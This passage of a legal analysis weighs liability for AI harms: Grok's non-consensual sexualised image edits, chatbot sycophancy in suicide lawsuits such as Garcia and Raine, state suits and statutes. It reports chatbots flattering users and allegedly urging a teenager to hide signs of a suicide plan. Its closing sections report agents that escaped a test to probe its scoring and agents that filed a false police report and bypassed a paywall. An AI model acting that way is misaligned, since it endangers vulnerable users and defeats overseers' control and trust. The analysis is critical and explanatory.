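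Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs must show that the misuse was foreseeable and that a safer design would have had benefits that outweighed its drawbacks. Foreseeability should be easy to prove. Reporters published the results of the Taylor Swift test in August 2025, nearly five months before the flood of images. In July 2025, according to the Jane Doe complaint, an xAI employee wrote that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team.

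The complaint says other companies filter sexual images out of the training data, hire experts to try to break the model before release, block suspicious requests, and run a second program that checks each picture before the user sees it. xAI's restriction of 15 January is also evidence that a safer design was possible. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but they may allow it as proof that the repair was feasible if the company denies that it was.

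xAI could reply that a filter cannot see consent. A swimwear seller and a woman editing her own holiday photo would also lose something if Grok refused all such edits. The reply is fair, but it is possible to work out how much it needs. Let w be the share of sexualised edits that the subject has not agreed to, h the average harm from each of those, and u the average loss to a lawful user whom the filter turns away. Ignoring the cost of the filter itself, blocking all such edits is worthwhile if

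w × h > (1 − w) × u.

Suppose that only one in ten of the images CCDH counted was made without consent, which seems generous to xAI. The filter is then worthwhile if the harm to a woman whom strangers have publicly undressed is more than nine times the annoyance to a user who has to edit a beach photo with other software. Most people would think the harm is far greater than that. For images of children, there is no lawful use to weigh against the harm.

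Al-Khatahtbeh's case shows a limit of this remedy. A filter that looks for bare skin would probably block the lingerie image but allow one that only removed her hijab. To prevent that, xAI would need a rule about changing the clothes of real people, which would also block more requests that are harmless.

xAI's better defence is legal. Strict liability for defective products generally covers physical harm, but Jane Doe alleges emotional distress and embarrassment. Her claims for defamation and invasion of privacy do not require a physical injury, but they also do not depend on whether a safer design was available. xAI can also argue about causation, because a determined user could have taken the same photo to a nudification site. That argument is weaker for the reply feature, since another site would not have posted the picture under the victim's own photo for her followers to see.

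### Did xAI encourage it?

To prove inducement, the plaintiffs would have to show that xAI took active steps that clearly encouraged people to sexualise others without their consent, and that it wanted this to happen. They can point to Musk's bikini picture, the sale of the spicy mode as a subscription benefit, and an early promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, which would be direct evidence of intent if proved.

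Each of the public steps has an innocent explanation. Musk put a bikini on an image of himself, so that edit was presumably consensual. The spicy mode also appeals to adults who want erotic pictures of invented people, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Smith & Wesson*, a feature's appeal to wrongdoers proves little if lawful customers like it too. xAI's written rules forbid the misuse, and Musk publicly threatened people who made illegal images. Together these points are a fairly strong answer to the charge that xAI invited misuse, especially on images of children.

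The subscription message is harder to explain. By 8 January, news outlets worldwide had reported what people were asking Grok to do, and Grok was answering those requests with a link to a payment page. xAI can say that the message was automatic and that people who asked for harmless edits received it too. Still, a company that knows what many of its customers want and responds by charging for it has done more than fail to stop them. Whether that is "clear" encouragement may depend on what xAI's staff wrote to one another that week, and the plaintiffs can demand those messages only if their claim survives a motion to dismiss.

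### Was any part made for abuse?

The result here depends on whether we judge Grok as a whole or a single feature. Grok as a whole also writes code and answers questions. Even the reply feature, which flooded X with sexualised images, produced many harmless pictures. On the CCDH and New York Times figures, between a third and three-fifths of its output was not sexualised, so a court could hardly say it lacked substantial lawful use.

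The spicy preset is a more promising target because xAI named it, gave it a button and advertised it. But a preset for adult content has a lawful use when the people in the pictures do not exist, so a plaintiff would do better to challenge how the preset worked on photographs of real people. xAI would call this a way of using the preset, not a part of the product. The plaintiff could answer that this function is separable in practice, because a programmer can switch the preset off for uploaded photos and leave it on for everything else. The case would then depend on whether xAI built anything specifically for real photographs. If the preset simply accepted any picture, xAI should probably win this point.

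### xAI's "neutral tool"

xAI used the phrase against Harwood in a dispute about a contract, so a victory there would not bind the victims. The claim that he should repay xAI's losses also sits awkwardly beside it. A company that was sure a neutral tool could not make it liable would mainly have legal costs to recover.

The phrase matters more for a Section 230 defence. xAI's best argument there is that the user supplied the photo and the unlawful intent, and that Grok treated the request like any other, as the software in *Dyroff* treated all its discussion groups. xAI could add that the "no restrictions" line only applied the same rules to sexual content as to everything else.

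X users requested these pictures, but Grok generated the exposed skin and published the results from its own account. In the Taylor Swift test, the reporter had not asked for nudity, so the preset added it. A court could accept that Grok is neutral between requests and still hold that xAI helped to create the images.

### Measuring what the features added

The preset's neutral version is the same image generator without the "spicy" button, where people who want nudity have to type a request. The Swift test and Jachimowicz and colleagues' finding about recommendations both suggest that the button would matter. But the Swift test, which a reporter ran, only shows what the preset can produce. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would have made such pictures without the button.

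The neutral version of the reply feature would offer the same edits but show them only to the person who asked. Comparing the two versions in an experiment would be difficult because everyone who sees a public reply learns that the request works. If researchers gave half of X's users private replies, that half would still see the pictures made by the other half and might make similar requests. The comparison would then understate the effect of public replies. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign whole countries or language groups to each version.

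The New York Times counted roughly 300,000 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk posted his bikini picture on 31 December, and 4.4 million in the nine days after. The whole increase can't be attributed to his post, because he had joined a trend that was already growing over a holiday, and both counts include harmless images. But xAI had opened the feature to everyone a week before the post, which is rough evidence that free access alone did not cause the increase.

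The other date is 8 January, when xAI began to charge. The Jane Doe complaint alleges that requests "did not slow down", and cites an estimate of 1,500 sexualised images an hour on the following day. The earlier rate was about 11,400 an hour based on CCDH's total, or about 8,300 based on the New York Times's. If the counts are comparable, which is uncertain, the rate fell by more than four-fifths. Some of the drop may reflect fading interest, or users who moved to the Grok app, but it fits the research on friction. The plaintiffs would then lose the claim that charging changed nothing, and xAI would have to explain why it left such an effective obstacle out for two weeks.

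xAI's best answer is that abusers sought Grok out. The Wyoming stepfather allegedly picked it because it refused less, and a man like that would have tried the next most permissive tool. This is plausible for people who make thousands of abusive images in private. It is much less plausible for those who saw a joke spreading on New Year's Day and typed three words under a stranger's photo. Nobody outside the company can tell how many there were of each, though X's records of who made a first request, and what they had seen beforehand, would go a long way towards an answer.

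The choice of feature therefore matters as much as the choice of test. A plaintiff who wants to prove a bad purpose will point to the spicy preset, because xAI named it and sold it. But most of the images researchers counted came from a plain text box with no suggestive label. For that feature, the argument about a missing safeguard is much stronger than any argument about what xAI wanted. If an experiment showed that public replies did not steer users at all, xAI would have a good answer to the charge that it invited the abuse, but it would still have to explain why it waited until 15 January to block the edits.

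## Chatbots that encourage harm in conversation

A chatbot can encourage harm in a sentence that nobody at the company wrote, approved or read, because the model generates it during the conversation, partly from what the user has just said. By contrast, someone at xAI chose the word "spicy", and a person would have had to write the menu app's scam script. Anyone who blames a chatbot's maker for inviting harm therefore has to examine how the company trained the model and what it built around it.

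The victim is usually different too. Fraud and fake nudes hurt someone outside the conversation, while most lawsuits over chatbot conversations concern users, many of them teenagers, who hurt or killed themselves.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. It can arise from an ordinary training method in which a company collects people's ratings of different replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. People like to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them.

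Suppose training scores each reply as

q + λa,

where q is a quality score from trained raters, a is the share of users who click "thumbs up", and λ is the weight the company gives to those clicks. A user says he has decided to stop taking his medicine. A candid reply has q = 0.8 and a = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and a = 0.8. If λ is 0.5, the candid reply wins by 1.05 to 1.00. If the company raises λ to 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.3. The company has changed one number and written no flattery, but training now favours it.

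Memory, which lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations, can also strengthen the effect. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI says that ChatGPT has had memory since 2024, switched on by default, and that the feature reinforces whatever users have said about themselves. Megan Garcia (2025), whose son died after using the app Character.AI, told the US Senate about "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Memory could also protect people, since a chatbot that retains signs of an earlier crisis could respond more carefully to the next one.

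A human-like persona can make agreement feel like friendship, and questions or offers at the end of a reply keep the conversation going. The goodbye study found that some companion apps also pressure users who try to leave. None of these features involves recommending anything harmful, but a lonely or deluded user may get hours of agreement from something that seems to know and care about them.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

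On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In a blog post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It said memory could also make the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy.

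The episode is unusually good evidence that a company's training choices can change what a chatbot encourages, because OpenAI itself attributed the change to its training. It also shows why users' approval is a poor safety check. The same user preferences that led the model to flatter people also helped the update pass its trial. OpenAI had given two versions of the model to different users and could have compared what each group went on to do, but it looked mainly at which version they liked.

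The update lasted only a few days. It does not explain the best-known death linked to ChatGPT, because Adam Raine died two weeks before the update's release, after using an earlier version of the same model.

### Measuring encouragement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile than people who got non-sycophantic ones. They also rated the replies higher and trusted the model more.

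That comparison comes close to measuring a steering effect because the researchers randomly assigned similar people to different versions. However, they measured what people intended to do about a quarrel, which is very different from suicide or violence.

Studies of more serious harms have weaker designs. The Florida complaint cites research by psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who posed as distressed teenagers and proposed harmful ideas to ten chatbots. Nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact, four supported dropping out of school, and three supported a veiled reference to suicide. No real teenagers took part, and with ten chatbots, a single chatbot's response changes a result by ten percentage points.

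The complaint also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. They judged more than half of 1,200 replies harmful. ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then the requested advice. On Davis's scale, much of this behavior counts as "allow" rather than "encourage", because the user made the request.

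A four-week study by the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the time spent, so loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, rather than the reverse.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looked for replies that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated potentially distorting conversations more favourably than others, which again suggests that a company cannot rely on user ratings to find the problem.

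### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots called "Characters". Users create some of them by supplying a name and a description, and the company's model supplies most of the rest. Sewell talked mainly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. In February 2024 he asked that Character, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" It replied, "please do my sweet king". He took his own life moments later.

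Nobody at Character Technologies wrote that reply, and taken literally it is harmless. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had supplied cloud computing and later licensed the model. In her May 2025 *Order* on the defendants' motions to dismiss, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed.

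The company argued that strict liability for defective products did not apply because its app was a service. Florida follows section 402A, which does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case, the parents of murdered students could not bring a product liability claim over the ideas in video games and films that had allegedly inspired the killer.

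Conway held that Character.AI counts as a product for claims about flaws in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it conveys. She drew on a 2022 Florida ruling about a driver who hit someone while allegedly distracted by the Lyft app. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the information it displayed. In the Character.AI case, Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

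Her examples of design were the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the Characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Her examples of content were sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The table also applies her distinction to features she did not discuss, so its last column is partly a prediction.

| Feature | Complaint about it | Which side of the line? |
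|---|---|---|
| No age check | Children can use an adult product | Design, according to the order |
| "Uhm", stuttering and typing dots | Users think a person is there | Design, according to the order |
| Memory on by default | Replies reinforce a user's state of mind | Probably design |
| Weight on users' approval in training | Replies flatter users | Disputed, but there is a good case for design |
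| One remark about suicide | The words encouraged a death | Content, according to the order |

Mannerisms such as "Uhm" are hard to classify because they are both design choices and part of what the chatbot says. One practical test is whether an engineer could describe the safer version without listing ideas that the chatbot must not express. Age checks pass easily, and so does giving less weight to users' clicks, although that would change millions of replies. A rule against romanticising death fails, however sensible it is, because it prohibits an idea.

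### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had challenged a law on behalf of young men it could not sell to. But she said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

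The company had compared its Characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the question was *how* the two were alike. Games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music that people have chosen. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company lets an AI system decide which posts to remove. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case, and she left the question open.

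In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis of whether chatbot replies are speech "cursory", and the criticism has some merit. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, users would lose something the First Amendment protects, even though no person chose each word. The judge's ruling on products is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on denying this. A claim about age checks would survive even if a higher court decided that every reply is speech.

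Conway also found that the defendants owed a duty of care. Florida law does not usually make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does. But she held that the defendants owed a duty because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She let Garcia's aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed because Google, unlike the social media firms in *Taamneh*, had allegedly known of the model's dangers and tailored its services to the company. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

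In July 2025 the court refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to a case citation in the National Law Review. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope". No higher court or jury tested Conway's distinction in this case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish.

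On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) tells users that the company hopes to find a buyer and will wind down the platform if nobody makes a suitable offer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", so the lawsuits were one of several causes. Bankruptcy normally halts suits against a company and makes the people suing it wait alongside its other creditors, so a family with a good claim may now recover little.

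### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports.

Their complaint alleges more than a failure to refuse. According to the excerpts in Florida's complaint, ChatGPT offered to help with a suicide note and gave practical information that Adam had not asked for. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan so that someone would stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. If that is accurate, the chatbot discouraged a step that might have saved him.

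The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The flags are strong evidence that the company could have detected the danger and interrupted the conversations. The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide proves less, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions it.

In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" and pointed out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, according to TechSpot. It also disputed causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to help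 more than 100 times.

The claim that the use was "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of this defence. A company that bans a particular use has evidently foreseen it, as the Georgia court observed of Snap's warning to drivers. The causation argument is much stronger, although 100 referrals also mean that the software repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered *Raine* and 12 similar cases to proceed together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused challenges to the complaints. Neither step decides whether ChatGPT was defective or whether Adam's alleged misuse excuses OpenAI.

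In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his belief that people were conspiring against him. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit because Adams's estate was already suing in state court. According to Courthouse News, Seeborg refused and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, though his ruling does not resolve the dispute itself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as reasoning that whether the model "encourages—rather than safeguards for—delusions" in a way that caused Adams's death is a separate question from whether it caused Soelberg's.

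### Is "misuse" the right word?

Adam's conversations count as misuse in the sense used so far, because they harmed him and OpenAI did not officially intend that harm. When OpenAI's lawyers call them misuse, they also mean that Adam was at fault.

Some users misuse a chatbot by turning it to a purpose of their own. Florida alleges that a student asked ChatGPT when a university building was busiest and how to operate a handgun, then killed two people there. The answers described in the complaint look more like permission than encouragement. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

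Adam told the chatbot how he felt, which is an ordinary way to use something designed for conversation. He didn't need to alter it or use it against anyone. The harm came mostly from the chatbot's replies. Calling this misuse is a little like saying a driver misuses a satnav by following it onto a closed road. The comparison is imperfect because the idea of suicide allegedly came from Adam, but he also allegedly looked for reasons to stop.

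It would be clearer to describe him as a vulnerable user whom the company should have expected, and to ask what the product should have done for him. His conduct can still matter to causation and the division of fault. Calling it "misuse" settles neither question and is likely to mislead in a case about a distressed child.

### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's design-defect claim uses both tests in *Barker* and the Restatement's test. The state argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm, that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and that a reasonable alternative design was available.

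The complaint is vague about that alternative. It proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", along with more safety testing. A court would need to know which features, what removing them would cost, and how many injuries it would prevent. The state could be much more specific by proposing, for example, that ChatGPT end or hand over a conversation after a set number of crisis flags.

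Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, alleging that it promised parents and others safety that its products lacked. The states also cite the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

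A deception claim does not require the state to show that ChatGPT is a product or that a particular reply caused a particular death. But it largely leaves open whether the chatbot's design invites misuse, because a company could comply with the law by advertising an equally sycophantic chatbot more modestly.

### What two statutes would change

The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. People could sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill follows the Restatement's test for defective design.

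The bill's definition of harm includes mental anguish and a highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", so a plaintiff would not always need a physical injury. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive liability, though OpenAI could still argue that a user's conduct caused the harm.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a child must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

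Under SB 243, a plaintiff can point to a missing protocol instead of proving what a better-trained model would have said. The law passed after Adam Raine's death, and it is unclear how well its definition of a companion chatbot fits a general assistant that some people use as a friend. A company might also satisfy much of the law with a protocol that offers a crisis line and lets the conversation continue, without making the chatbot less sycophantic.

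### Does a maker invite what its model says?

The case for treating a chatbot's encouragement as the maker's own invitation can be put in five steps:

1. A company chooses how to train its chatbot and what features to build around it.
2. Those choices predictably make the chatbot encourage some users' harmful plans more often than a neutral version would.
3. That encouragement leads some users to harm that they would otherwise have avoided.
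4. A company is as responsible for encouragement that it predictably produces as for words that its staff wrote.
5. So the company invites the harm.

Premise 1 is true, though customers also shape a chatbot when they write a Character's description or fill its memory.

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that models are unpredictable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that nobody can trace a given output to specific programming. But a company can predict roughly how often a kind of output will occur without predicting any particular instance. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If the chatbot encouraged just one in 10,000 of them, that would be about 120 people a week. OpenAI could be almost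 certain that some such cases would occur, even though it could not identify them in advance.

A California statute partly bars this objection. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or did not cause it.

The harder part of premise 2 is the comparison with a neutral version, which here is presumably the same model with less weight on users' approval, or with memory and persona switched off. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that such a change can greatly affect flattery, but no one outside the companies knows how much it affects encouragement of suicide.

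Premise 3 is the hardest to prove in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people in crisis use each version, and that 12 die with the sycophantic version and 10 with the neutral one, so the design has caused two deaths. A family that knows only these totals can show at most a one-in-six chance that their child was one of the two, and a civil court normally requires more than one in two. A state suing on behalf of the public can rely on the totals, but a family needs evidence specific to its case. The transcript may provide it, as Christal McGee's alleged words did in *Maynard*. A chatbot may also prevent some deaths by directing people to help, and a fair comparison has to count those too.

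A user's responsibility weakens premise 3 when the user is a capable adult who has read a warning and chosen to take the risk. It weakens the premise much less when the user is 14 or has delusions, particularly if the chatbot has been strengthening those delusions. *Weirum*, the radio contest case, shows that a company can still be liable when people respond foreseeably to its encouragement.

Free speech bears on premise 4. According to the think tank AEI, Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over media that allegedly drove young people to suicide. A family suing a novelist over the same dialogue would almost certainly lose, but a novelist does not answer one reader's messages at night after that reader has announced a plan to die. In the university shooting case, the widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow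 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The free speech objection is strongest against a court order about what a chatbot may say, and weaker against a claim about age checks or how the company trained the chatbot.

Premise 4 is also too strong as written. If an employee had deliberately typed those words, they would show what the company's own staff wanted, but a training choice that predictably produces them shows at most that the company accepted a risk. OpenAI had nothing to gain from Adam's death, so a claim of inducement would fail. The argument should conclude only that the *design* invites the harm, meaning that it has a positive steering effect, and that the maker is responsible if it should have foreseen this and could reasonably have avoided it. That is a claim under defect law or negligence. Measurements of sycophancy are central to it, and a company that trains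 on users' approval without testing for sycophancy has a poor excuse for not having them.

### When there is no user to invite

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Iowa's October suit included a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

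OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no customer misuse that the design could have encouraged, warned against or blocked. The law does not treat an AI agent as a second wrongdoer whose free choice might excuse its maker, even if the scoring system could be said to have "invited" the agents to cheat. The relevant questions are whether OpenAI contained the agents properly and how quickly it noticed that they had escaped.

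The same is true of some agents that ordinary customers use. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed against five AI developers, alleges that agents acting without human control submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. A customer who asks an agent for public election figures has made a lawful request, even if the agent breaks into a database to get them. If the customer asks for the break-in, a person has chosen to do wrong, and the question is again whether the design made that choice more or less likely.
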